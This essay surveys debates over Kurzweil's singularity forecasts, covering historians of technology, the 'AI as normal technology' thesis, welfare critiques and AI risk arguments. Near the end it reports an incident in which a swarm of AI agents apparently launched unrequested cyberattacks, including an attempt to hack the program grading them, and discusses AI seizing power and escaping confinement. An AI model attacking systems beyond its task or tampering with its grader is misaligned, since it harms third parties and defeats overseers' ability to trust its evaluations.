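Fisher and Severini conclude that the camps disagree mainly about history. They use "transformationalists" for people who expect AI to remake society and "skeptics" for their opponents. Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, think this change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics, such as Modis, make long-range forecasts of their own, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make them. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

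Modis assumes that growth in nature and growth in history follow the same law. Fisher and Severini accept an S-curve for something with a built-in maximum, such as the share of a population that goes online, although Modis set the ceiling for American internet use far too low. They argue that fitting an S-curve to the history of technology, which has no maximum known in advance, assumes what the curve is supposed to explain. Kurzweil makes the opposite assumption, that a pattern he traces back to the early universe will hold for a few more decades. Fisher and Severini think Kurzweil's side has more to prove, because it has to show that a machine can be intelligent, that the past is a reliable guide over such long periods and that growth will stay exponential. Anyone who calls the outcome inevitable has to be certain of all three.

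## The argument for starting from technology already in use

Kurzweil and Modis disagree about whether the curves will bend, but both of them measure what technology can do. Other critics would rather measure what people do with it. Their case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A technology affects people when they use it, not when somebody invents it.
2. Use spreads slowly and unevenly, and old technologies persist alongside new ones.
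3. These patterns will hold over the period of the forecast.
4. So a forecast should begin with the technology people use now, and anyone who expects a departure from the pattern should have to produce evidence for it.

Historians and economists have collected a lot of evidence for the first two premises. The third is the weakest, because evidence about the past supports it only indirectly, and because AI might speed up the steps that slowed earlier technologies.

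The first premise needs a qualification, because people also react to technologies they only expect. Investors pay for factories, students choose careers and governments write laws with future machines in mind. These effects come from the forecast, so they can occur even if the machines never work.

### Horses on the way to Moscow

The British historian David Edgerton makes the historical case in *The Shock of the Old* (2006), a global history of technology since 1900. In *From innovation to use*, Edgerton (1999) had already complained that most English-speaking historians of technology were writing about innovation and had confused it with technology. He argues that historians who look at what people used will find an "invisible world" of technologies.

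The London Review of Books reviewer of *The Shock of the Old* thought the horse might be the book's most surprising case. Hitler's troops took far more horses towards Moscow in 1941 than Napoleon had, and the German army still had 1.2 million in 1945. A timeline of inventions would not show this, because engineers had been building lorries for decades by then. Germany never had enough lorries, or enough fuel, to do without horses.

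New weapons could also matter less than their fame suggests. More people died making Germany's V-2 rocket than died in its attacks, and Shapin reports in *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology* that Edgerton calls the country's investment in it "economically and militarily irrational".

Even apparent breakthroughs can consist largely of old parts. In 2004 NASA's experimental X-43A set a speed record for aircraft with air-breathing engines. Edgerton points out that a B-52 bomber built in the 1950s carried it into the air. The X-43A used a supersonic version of the ramjet, an engine that had powered a British missile designed in the 1950s. It flew only a little faster than pilots had flown in the 1960s.

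The example of the horse shows only that replacement takes a long time. Someone who predicted in 1900 that motor vehicles would soon replace army horses would have been right about the change but decades too early. Kurzweil could accept this and move his dates later. Edgerton also chose his cases, as Kurzweil chose his curves, and other technologies have spread quickly. Mobile phones, for example, went from an expensive novelty to an ordinary possession in much of the world within about twenty years.

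Edgerton's more general point does not depend on the choice of cases. He writes that "alternatives exist for nearly all technologies," as quoted in American Scientist, so the importance of a new technology is the difference between using it and using the next best thing. To predict what an AI tutor will do for a pupil, a forecaster has to ask what the pupil would otherwise have had, which could be a good teacher, a textbook or nothing.

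### The book that came by sea

Quiggin found an example of uneven change while waiting to review Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. In 2005 his copy took six weeks to arrive from its American publisher, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a new American book to come by steamship. Air freight would have cost Quiggin as much as the book itself. But his great-grandfather's only faster means of communication was the telegraph, while anyone with an internet connection in 2005 could download shelves of books in minutes for a few cents.

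Quiggin thought this was typical. People whose lives centred on computers had seen unprecedented change, while progress elsewhere had become very slow. The average American spent more time travelling by car to shops and work than a generation earlier, often at lower speeds. He judged that nothing biotechnology had produced in recent decades compared with penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

Quiggin wrote that believers in the singularity either ignore the lack of progress in transport or say it will soon stop mattering. They argue that slow cars won't be a problem if people can upload their minds and send them at the speed of light, and that nobody will need to ship objects if people can assemble anything from raw atoms. Quiggin found this unconvincing because believers were answering a lack of progress in one field with a promise of progress in another.

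But his own example supports a modest version of the reply. Two years after his review, Amazon began selling the Kindle, and readers could soon download many new books in seconds. The post was no faster, but readers of those books no longer needed it. The substitution worked because they wanted the text and could do without the paper. Downloads can't replace a bus journey or a hip operation so easily, so the forecaster has to find out, field by field, how much of what people want is information.

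Quiggin published the review on 19 October 2026 and again six weeks later. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) adds that coding and mathematics may change radically while other fields stay largely unaffected. He finds this a little more plausible than an AI takeover of the economy, though he says nobody can tell for sure.

### Why use spreads slowly

Part of the delay is arithmetic. A technology's contribution to economic growth depends on the size of the sector that uses it:

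contribution to growth = sector's share of the economy × productivity growth in that sector

If a new machine raises productivity by 5 per cent a year in industries that make up 2 per cent of the economy, it adds only 0.1 percentage points to national growth. It has to spread to a fifth of the economy to add a full point. Steam power is an example of this slow start. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first so small.

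The rest of the delay comes from reorganisation. Steam moved workers into factories, and electricity required new production lines. Many factory owners first replaced their steam engine with one big electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts, and gained little. The large gains came decades after electric motors went on sale, when owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines to suit the work.

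People also need time to learn what a technology is good for. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026), who studies technology and society, describes adoption as a social process in which people learn from one another. Hype gets people to experiment, but they keep using only what they find useful, and most wait to adopt a technology until its usefulness is obvious. Vinsel thinks people are adopting generative AI this way.

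Some people who build AI accept the distinction between capability and use. In Outlook India's *AI’s Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes AI's progress as a "very fast exponential" but says its capabilities take time to spread. He says the economic impact could still become much greater if development froze at current levels. He attributes the delay to friction inside companies, uncertain regulation and institutional inertia.

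### Will the pattern hold?

The historical record is long but contains few cases that resemble AI. The IMF's examples of general-purpose technologies, meaning those that people can apply across most of the economy, are steam, electricity and computing. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much three cases can prove. If all of n past cases followed a pattern, and we know nothing else, the probability that the next case breaks it is:

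1/(n + 2)

With three cases, the chance of an exception is one in five. Eighteen cases would lower it to one in twenty, but reaching eighteen would mean including technologies that resemble AI less, such as the tractor and the telephone. Based on history, then, slow change is the best first guess, but there is still a sizeable chance of an exception.

There are also specific reasons to suspect that AI may change the economy faster than earlier technologies did. A company can deliver a new AI model to all its customers on the same day, whereas electricity needed wires. AI might also do some of the reorganising that used to take people decades, or speed up the research that produces better AI. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes how researchers disagree about how much AI already speeds up that research. Evidence of this kind, if it holds up,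 is what a forecast of faster change needs.

### Trends, laws and destiny

In *Googling the Future*, the scholar David Sanford Horner objects to the certainty of Kurzweil's forecasts. He observes that Kurzweil writes that the distinction between human and machine will disappear, without even a cautionary "may". Horner sees in this certainty an old belief that history obeys laws, and he compares Kurzweil to Karl Marx and the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer. He accuses Kurzweil of mistaking something temporary, local and limited for a permanent principle.

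The philosopher Karl Popper had attacked such beliefs under the name of historicism. In *The same old historicism, now on AI*, Perone applies Popper's critique to Kurzweil, objecting only to the claim that his predictions are scientific. Popper distinguished a law, which holds everywhere, from a trend, which lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it. The doubling of transistor density is a trend. It continued only because chip companies kept hiring more researchers, and if they had stopped, growth would have slowed without breaking any law of nature.

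Popper also argued that people cannot predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could say today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. Kurzweil has a reply in his 2005 book, where he says that physicists can predict the behaviour of a gas even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. This is a reasonable defence of his computing chart, which averages over many companies and methods. It is a weaker defence of his forecast of brain-linking robots, since they depend on a few particular discoveries.

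Horner objects on ethical grounds that forecasts like Kurzweil's devalue human choice. He finds in Kurzweil's book the sense of historical inevitability that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin criticised, and thinks it implies a loss of human freedom. Predicting choices does not in itself remove them. Shopkeepers predict that more people will buy umbrellas when it rains, and the customers still choose. The danger is that people who believe an outcome is certain will stop trying to influence it. Edgerton's work supports Horner here, because if nearly every technology has alternatives, somebody had to choose between them. The Independent's *The Shock of the Old, by David Edgerton* praises Edgerton for correcting histories that emphasise "inevitability over choice".

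Bess makes the related objection that Kurzweil gives history a destiny. He compares Kurzweil to the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel and the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who also saw the universe as growing towards a goal, like an acorn becoming an oak. Bess understands the appeal of a story that gives meaning to past suffering. But nobody can step outside history to check it, and he thinks it lacks a sense of the tragic. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, and people still have the means to destroy themselves.

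People can test Kurzweil's forecast for 2029, though not his story of a universe that is waking up. Bess's point about nuclear war is harder for him to answer. Kurzweil's curves follow the twentieth century as it happened, without a nuclear war, so they don't show how likely one was. His 2005 book has a chapter on the dangers of new technologies, but he doesn't allow for them in his dates.

### A critic of all forecasting

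Horner thinks forecasting is "conceptually and logically flawed", however good the evidence and technique, and calls it "essentially fraudulent", so he does not want to replace Kurzweil's forecast with a better one. If he is right, critics can't use his argument against Kurzweil's curves and then predict that people will adopt AI slowly. That prediction also extends a past pattern into the future, and slow adoption may turn out to be as temporary as the rapid improvement of chips.

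Horner's position is consistent. He calls for an ethics of technology-in-use, borrowing Edgerton's term, and for ways of handling uncertainty that require no knowledge of the future. But nobody can avoid forecasting entirely. A company that builds a power station to last forty years is forecasting demand for electricity, even if it never writes the forecast down. Horner's argument is a useful warning against certainty. A realistic forecaster must also show, with a record of results, that some forecasts are reliably better than others, a claim Horner rejects.

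### Does the future distract from the present?

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a different complaint in *If and Then*, his 2007 critique of the ethics of nanotechnology. He described a common form of argument in which a writer starts with something that might become possible and ends up treating it as a problem that needs attention now. For example, a writer might say that if engineers learn to connect brains to computers, then people will need rules about who may read their thoughts. Nordmann argued that ethical attention is scarce and should not go to implausible futures while present technologies need it.

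His complaint fits parts of the debate about Kurzweil well. A hospital committee that spends an afternoon discussing robots that would work inside capillaries has less time to discuss the software that already reads the hospital's scans.

The best reply came from the philosopher Rebecca Roache in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She argued that ethicists should concentrate on what is most valuable, and that how speculative an issue is should not decide how much attention it gets. An unlikely event can deserve attention if enough depends on it. In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, it has become expensive to change. This strengthens Roache's case, because ethicists who waited until a technology was in widespread use would often be too late.

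Roache's reply works only where early attention can achieve something. It justifies work on safety standards for AI systems that companies are about to build, but it is weaker for devices that nobody knows how to design, because rules written now would probably address the wrong problems. Distinguishing these cases requires an estimate of which technologies are likely and when, so answering Nordmann's question about attention also requires forecasting.

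### AI as normal technology

The best-known attempt to forecast AI from historical patterns is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades. They call this the median outcome and have not tried to put probabilities on it.

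They mainly argue that capability passes through several stages before it affects society, and that each stage has its own speed limit. They use the economists' distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion, and add adoption, the decision to use a product. In AI, the inventions are new methods such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and adaptation and gives an example of each stage.

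| Stage | Example | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Research problems that nobody has solved |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Models that are capable but unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people need to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations and laws that have to change |

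The gap between a model and a product can be wide. If an AI system gets each step of a task right 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish a twenty-step task without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time. That rate may be good enough for a first draft of some code but not for filing a tax return.

The last stage is the least predictable, because it often requires many people to act together. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the consequences of failing to modernise it are obvious. The guide also distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can give millions of people a new feature overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT got its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of users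 chose them on any given day.

Faster research need not bring equally fast change, because development, commercialization and adoption are separate stages. If a capability would take two years to develop, three to become a product and fifteen to spread, and AI made the first two stages ten times faster, the total would fall only from 20 years to 15.5.

But a delay does not by itself prevent rapid change. If inventions arrived ten times as often and each still took fifteen years to spread, society would eventually absorb ten times as many a year. A fixed delay of fifteen years would move Kurzweil's date for the Singularity from 2045 to 2060 without changing the shape of his curve. For change to stay slow, there must also be a limit on how much change people and institutions can handle at once. The evidence from factories makes such a limit plausible, but it doesn't show how high the limit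 is or whether AI could raise it.

### People as well as machines

Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society follows. They particularly object to the idea of AI as an agent that determines its own future. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, so companies, professions and governments have many chances to shape them. Many limits on an AI system's power, such as laws and institutions, lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They therefore think that even self-improving AI would not lead to superintelligence.

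Kurzweil treats the arrival of human-level AI, which he predicts for 2029, as a turning point. Narayanan and Kapoor summarise a follow-up essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, as arguing that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. On their view, even if human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil could still be wrong about the years that follow.

Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, published a forecast for 2026. They call his technical predictions eerily accurate but say he got the social effects mostly wrong, which he conceded. AI companions surprised most observers, while the AI election manipulation that many expected had not materialised when they wrote in 2025. They therefore want institutions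 to build resilience, the ability to cope with unforeseen effects. Horner could support that policy, since it requires very little knowledge of the future.

### What "normal" means

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", they mean that people should treat it as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. They count electricity and the internet as normal too. The word has caused much confusion. It does not mean that AI is mundane, that its effects will be small or predictable, or that it will stop improving. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, some readers came round to their view, but Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they had misunderstood it, because the two predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing fast. They are also not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, and they avoid writing "a normal technology" because their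 view covers everything that people call AI, not one particular kind.

Many readers still find the word "normal" odd. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer, Yascha Mounk, says that something on the scale of electricity still feels "pretty abnormal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the advanced AI Narayanan and Kapoor describe sounds much like human-level AI. Audrey Watters, a critic of AI in education, rejects the label in a talk called *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor admit that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but they added "normal" to mark their opposition to people who see AI as an exception.

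The law professor Paul Ohm considers this contrast the main strength of the phrase. He argues in Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, that it puts the burden of proof on those who think the coming decades of AI will be unlike anything before. This restates the conclusion of the argument from use in legal terms. A burden of proof is a sensible rule for people deciding what to believe first, but it doesn't help them decide how much to prepare for an exception they think has, say, a one in ten chance.

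Narayanan and Kapoor present their claim as a description of AI today, a prediction and a prescription, which makes it harder to test. They say, for instance, that many limits on AI are external and should be. If governments and companies removed those limits, the prediction could fail because nobody followed the prescription. The guide also reduces the thesis to a causal chain between capability and effect, which Narayanan and Kapoor call a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. Someone can accept that chain and still think AI will pass along it in five years, so the claim that it will take decades needs its own evidence.

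Narayanan and Kapoor's scheme also fits awkwardly with Edgerton's history. As David Hochfelder notes in a review of *The Shock of the Old*, Edgerton thinks historians have tied technology too closely to "invention," "innovation," and "diffusion," the terms that Narayanan and Kapoor use. A forecaster who follows one new technology through these stages can measure its progress but may overlook what people use instead, as a forecaster counting lorries in 1941 would have missed the horses.

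The two acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. If they are wrong, they think they will probably be completely wrong, because their view and that of *AI 2027* rest on different accounts of how technology changes society. In 2025 they expected the world to look much the same in 2027, but they decline to offer a scenario for 2035 or 2045. They say that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

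## Whether Kurzweil's future would be good for people

Kurzweil could be right that the singularity will arrive in 2045 but wrong that people will like it, and it could be a disaster. If it never arrives, people could be worse off than they might have been, because many would die of diseases that faster research would have cured. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

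A forecast of the singularity and a judgement of it therefore need separate evidence:

chance of a good singularity = chance that it comes × chance that it goes well if it comes

Someone who thinks the singularity has an 80 per cent chance of happening, and an even chance of going well if it does, should give Kurzweil's happy version a probability of 40 per cent. His curves of computing power are relevant only to whether the singularity will happen. To argue that it would go well, he turns to the history of human welfare, which he covers at length in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

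### The record of progress

Kurzweil argues that technology has already made life far better, by measures that hardly anyone disputes. According to a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he credits the law of accelerating returns with improving nearly every aspect of human life. The review cites his figures that extreme poverty halved between 1998 and 2018 and that 87 per cent of the world can now read. The science writer Sam Kean, in *We Are the Borg* in The American Scholar, doubts most of Kurzweil's dates but finds his account of progress against poverty and disease stirring.

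Kurzweil expects the improvement to speed up. According to a New York Times review excerpted in The Capital Spectator's *Book Bits* (2024), he promises that in the 2030s solar power will dominate the world's energy supply, most consumer goods will be free, and people will easily be able to provide for everyone's needs.

Kurzweil's historical figures hold up well. The World Bank estimates that extreme poverty fell by more than two-thirds over those twenty years, a larger fall than the review reports. Progress has slowed sharply since 2020. The Bank raised its poverty line to $3 a day in 2025, and about 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, still live on less. Life expectancy dropped during the pandemic and then recovered. The United Nations estimates that it rose 8.4 years between 1995 and 2024, to 73.3. That is about 106 days a year, consistent with the figure of more than a hundred days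 in the essays Kurzweil reissued in 2020.

The connection with computing is much weaker. At one doubling a year, computing power per dollar would have increased about 500-million-fold between 1995 and 2024, while life expectancy grew by 13 per cent. Extreme poverty barely fell in the early 2020s, although computers kept getting cheaper. Literacy can't rise above 100 per cent, so most of its growth is already over. The record is good evidence that life improves as technology does, but it gives little reason to expect exponential improvement.

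It also leaves open how much of the credit belongs to technology. According to the World Bank, China accounted for about three-quarters of the worldwide fall in the number of extremely poor people over four decades. The fall there began when the government let farmers sell part of their crops for profit. The farmers also needed fertiliser and better seed, but much of that technology had existed for years before the change in policy let them benefit from it.

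### Kurzweil's own list of dangers

Kurzweil does not think a good outcome is guaranteed. The American Scholar quotes him as saying that people will transform life for the better by 2045 if they can meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges, but "if we fail, our very survival is in question." The book ends with the dangers of nuclear weapons, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI.

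According to the Cato Institute, Kurzweil has a technical defence for most of these dangers. AI could make nuclear command systems less likely to act on a faulty sensor. Laboratories could sequence a new virus in about a day and quickly design a vaccine. Protective nanobots could act as an immune system against nanobots that copy themselves out of control. For AI itself, he distinguishes deliberate misuse from two kinds of misalignment. In outer misalignment, developers give a system a goal that differs from what they really want. In inner misalignment, the system learns harmful ways of reaching its goal. He puts some hope in voluntary rules, such as the Asilomar AI Principles and a pledge against autonomous weapons, but admits that the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel have not taken the pledge.

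The Cato reviewer points out that protective nanobots would have to be in place around the world before the dangerous ones began to multiply. Accelerating returns would help attackers as well as defenders, so Kurzweil's curves give no reason to expect the defence to come first. The most encouraging figure in the review is the 85 per cent fall in the world's active nuclear warheads, from 64,449 in 1986 to about 9,440 now. That happened largely because Washington and Moscow ended the Cold War and agreed to scrap them, and had little to do with new technology.

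### Relationships and meaning

Richard Eckersley, an Australian researcher who studies well-being, could see almost no connection between the world Kurzweil described and what makes people healthy and happy. He was responding to *Reinventing humanity* (2006), a magazine article in which Kurzweil presented the singularity to general readers. In The Futurist's *Techno-Utopia and Human Values* (2006), Eckersley argues that health and happiness come from relationships and interests that give life meaning. Close personal relationships matter most, he writes, and belonging matters more than being rich.

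He also doubted that people wanted that world. In his surveys, only a fifth to a quarter of young people believed in the kind of technical fixes Kurzweil favours, and about three-quarters thought science and technology were alienating people from each other and from nature. But in work he published in 1997, almost 70 per cent said science and technology offered the best hope of meeting the challenges ahead. These views are consistent if young people think technology is necessary but not enough. The surveys measured young people's beliefs about technology, which may differ from its effects on them.

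In *Ray Kurzweil Responds to Richard Eckersley*, Kurzweil (2006) accused Eckersley of romanticising the past. Two hundred years ago people had no antibiotics and no understanding of sanitation, and one infection could ruin a family. He added that much of modern technology serves the relationships Eckersley values. The telephone lets people talk when they are far apart, and the internet lets them form communities around shared interests rather than where they live.

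Kurzweil and Eckersley both got some of the history wrong. Kurzweil claims that life expectancy was in the 30s even without counting infant deaths, and that Schubert's death at 31 and Mozart's at 35 were typical. In England and Wales in 1841, a five-year-old could expect to live to about 55. Eckersley was therefore right that early deaths pulled the average down, but he passed over them too quickly. Around 1800, roughly four in ten children worldwide died before age five. Anyone who measures well-being by close relationships has to count those deaths as an enormous loss.

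Still, a comparison with 1800 doesn't answer Eckersley, who was asking what more technology would add to lives that are already long. Social media is a better test, since billions of people use it for the purpose Kurzweil had in mind. Before the 2020 American election, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran two randomised experiments with about 35,000 participants, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). Some participants left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, while a control group left for only the first week. At the end, those who had stayed off Facebook scored 0.06 standard deviations better than the control group on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and those who had stayed off Instagram scored 0.04 better. An improvement of 0.06 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

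People felt a little better without Facebook, which counts slightly against Kurzweil because the technology is supposed to bring them together. But the effect is too small to give Eckersley much support. The experiments measured what happens when one person leaves and their friends stay, so they can't show how people would feel if nobody had social media. They also took place in the weeks before an election, when being on Facebook may be especially unpleasant.

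Other critics argue that some of what people value depends on the difficulties Kurzweil wants to remove. In the 2024 book, he wonders whether people will still climb Mount Everest when virtual reality can take them there. The American Scholar's reviewer answers that half the attraction was the danger and half was the challenge. Sarosiek (2025) makes a similar argument about death in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*. She thinks people find things meaningful partly because they can lose them, and that Kurzweil never asks whether a life without death would be meaningless or merely endless.

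The obvious reply is that people can refuse the technology. Climbers can leave the headset at home, and few people refuse cancer treatment on the grounds that death gives life its meaning. The objection gets stronger if people lose that choice, for example because employers expect their staff to have a brain implant. Experiments on present-day users can settle Eckersley's point about relationships but not Sarosiek's about death, because nobody has yet lived without expecting to die.

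### Who benefits and who has power

Sarosiek also expects that only a privileged few will have access to advanced biotechnology and to brains connected to the cloud, which would widen the gap between social classes. Kurzweil has long known of this objection, and in Edge's *One Half an Argument* he takes up Jaron Lanier's fear that the rich may get opportunities that others do not. His usual answer is that a new technology is expensive and works badly at first but is cheap by the time it works well, as happened with mobile phones.

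The answer is good for some things and not for others, as a simple formula shows:

computing power a person can buy = money spent × computing power per dollar

If one person spends a thousand times as much as another on computing, she gets a thousand times as much computing power, however fast prices fall. Both get more each year, but the ratio stays the same. This hardly matters for vaccines, since a good one protects rich and poor patients equally, but it matters a great deal when people compete, as in lawsuits, elections and job interviews. The richer person's advantage would disappear only if extra computing power stopped being useful beyond some level that everyone could afford.

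Prices also don't always fall by themselves. In 2000 a year's supply of the best HIV drugs cost more than $10,000. The next year, after campaigners and governments had fought over patents, an Indian manufacturer offered a generic version to aid organisations for $350. Improvements in manufacturing could not explain such a large drop in one year.

Kurzweil expects AI to create enough wealth to fund a stronger safety net for people who lose their work, including a basic income paid regularly to everyone. The Cato Institute notes that he concedes the payment won't replace the sense of purpose people get from a job. He assumes that governments will share the wealth once there is plenty of it. But giving all 800 million of the world's poorest people the full $3 a day would cost about $880 billion a year, or around half of 1 per cent of world output at the same prices. Although humanity could already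 afford this, wars, weak governments and a lack of political will prevent it, and greater abundance would not automatically remove those obstacles.

Critics on different sides of politics worry that the technology will give governments too much power. Sarosiek fears that states or companies with access to people's neural data could monitor or even rewrite their thoughts. The Cato reviewer, who shares much of Kurzweil's dislike of regulation, worries that Kurzweil overlooks that governments will use AI to watch and censor their citizens. The young people in The Futurist's article were almost twice as likely to expect governments to use new technologies to watch and regulate people as to expect these technologies to empower people and strengthen democracy.

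Kurzweil told Eckersley that electronic communication is highly democratising because nobody controls it centrally. He recalled predicting in the mid-1980s that communication networks would bring down the Soviet Union. His claim that such communication is democratising was easier to believe in 2006. Governments have since learned to block websites and track phones, and China has combined a huge internet with heavy censorship. The concern about surveillance is therefore based on what people can observe now, although Sarosiek's version, in which governments read thoughts, depends on devices that don't yet exist.

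In a dialogue in the 2024 book, an imaginary sceptic called Cassandra asks who will control the technology and how people will share it. Sarosiek complains that Kurzweil answers such questions as if they were engineering problems. Kurzweil has been equally brisk about people who refuse to merge with machines. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he says they will hardly notice the singularity, except that machine intelligence will seem to them like "transcendent servants". His answer is reassuring only if the machines continue to serve people.

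### Fast progress without the happy ending

Some of the people who took the singularity most seriously did not look forward to it. Vernor Vinge wrote in his 1993 paper that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added, in a line Smith quotes on a Times of Israel blog, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." Vinge doubted that people could keep such a machine confined, because it would think much faster than they could.

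Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, became alarmed when he read an early copy of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 Wired article, he compared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but Joy feared that small groups could misuse the newer technologies with knowledge alone, and that the products would then copy themselves. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research.

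Joy's argument depends on how many people could do the damage. Suppose each person who can make a lethal virus has a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing one in any year. If a thousand people have the ability, the chance of at least one release is about 10 per cent a year. If a million people have it, the expected number of releases is about a hundred a year. So the falling prices that help Kurzweil answer the objection about access make Joy's problem worse. The economist Noah Smith, who says he loves AI, sees a substantial chance that it will kill most people within a decade or two by designing such viruses. He wrote this in his introduction to *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, an article by Fist and Khan, two researchers from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They accept that slowing AI could delay new cures, but want the government to prepare in case it has to slow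 AI.

Kurzweil's most basic reason for confidence is that he expects people to merge with AI, which would leave no rival species to lose control of. This is hard to rely on because his own dates put human-level AI sixteen years before the merger is complete. During those years, people would have to control very capable machines without having fully merged with them.

Amodei thinks AI could bring benefits almost as large as those Kurzweil predicts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that it could cure most major diseases in five to ten years and create a world of abundance. But he wants companies to slow down. Semafor reports that he had already called disaster plausible though not inevitable, whether from AI seizing power, autocratic states using it for repression, or individuals using it to make biological weapons. He then became convinced that AI companies were moving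 too fast, because AI had begun to help build its successors faster and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including an attempt to hack the program that graded them.

Amodei can point to a real attack, whereas Joy and Vinge had to argue from machines that nobody had built. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that present systems sometimes behave in ways their developers neither want nor expect. It is weaker evidence for the larger disaster, which also depends on how fast capabilities grow and how well defenders respond.

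Amodei proposed three steps: AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the speed of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace development, and Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

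In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that he thinks the right choices can make the risks of building AI very small. He rejected the idea that it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He proposed laws that would require safety tests and limit how fast AI improves itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that these could include a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successor, and that Anthropic has delayed work on its own next model by at least six weeks.

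Amodei runs a company that sells AI and was preparing to list its shares, so he has reasons to exaggerate AI's power and to oppose a complete halt. Other critics share his fears but think he asks for too little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

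Kurzweil expects technology to save most of the roughly 60 million people who die every year, which is a reason to resist any delay. But those deaths are about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Even if the singularity would prevent all of them, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of a disaster that killed everybody by more than 0.75 percentage points. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. If Lifland is right that the research needs many more years, a short delay might achieve little, while a longer one would lead to more deaths and be harder to enforce.

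## How the predictions and the critics' own forecasts have fared

How much a year's delay matters depends on when these machines would otherwise arrive, and Kurzweil cites his record as a reason to believe his dates. He often says that 86 per cent of his predictions have been correct, but outside volunteers who checked the predictions in the same book put the figure at 42 per cent or lower. His critics have made fewer dated forecasts, but some of those dates have also passed.

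### Eighty-six per cent

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) assessed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two categories together account for 127 of the 147, or 86 per cent.

By "essentially correct" Kurzweil meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a year or two. He defends this standard by saying that his predictions were for whole decades and that his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. If one passed in 2033, Kapor would win the money, but Kurzweil thinks his own view of the future would still have been essentially correct. He has a point about the view of the future, but he took up forecasting to get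 the timing right, and an inventor who is four years early can go bankrupt.

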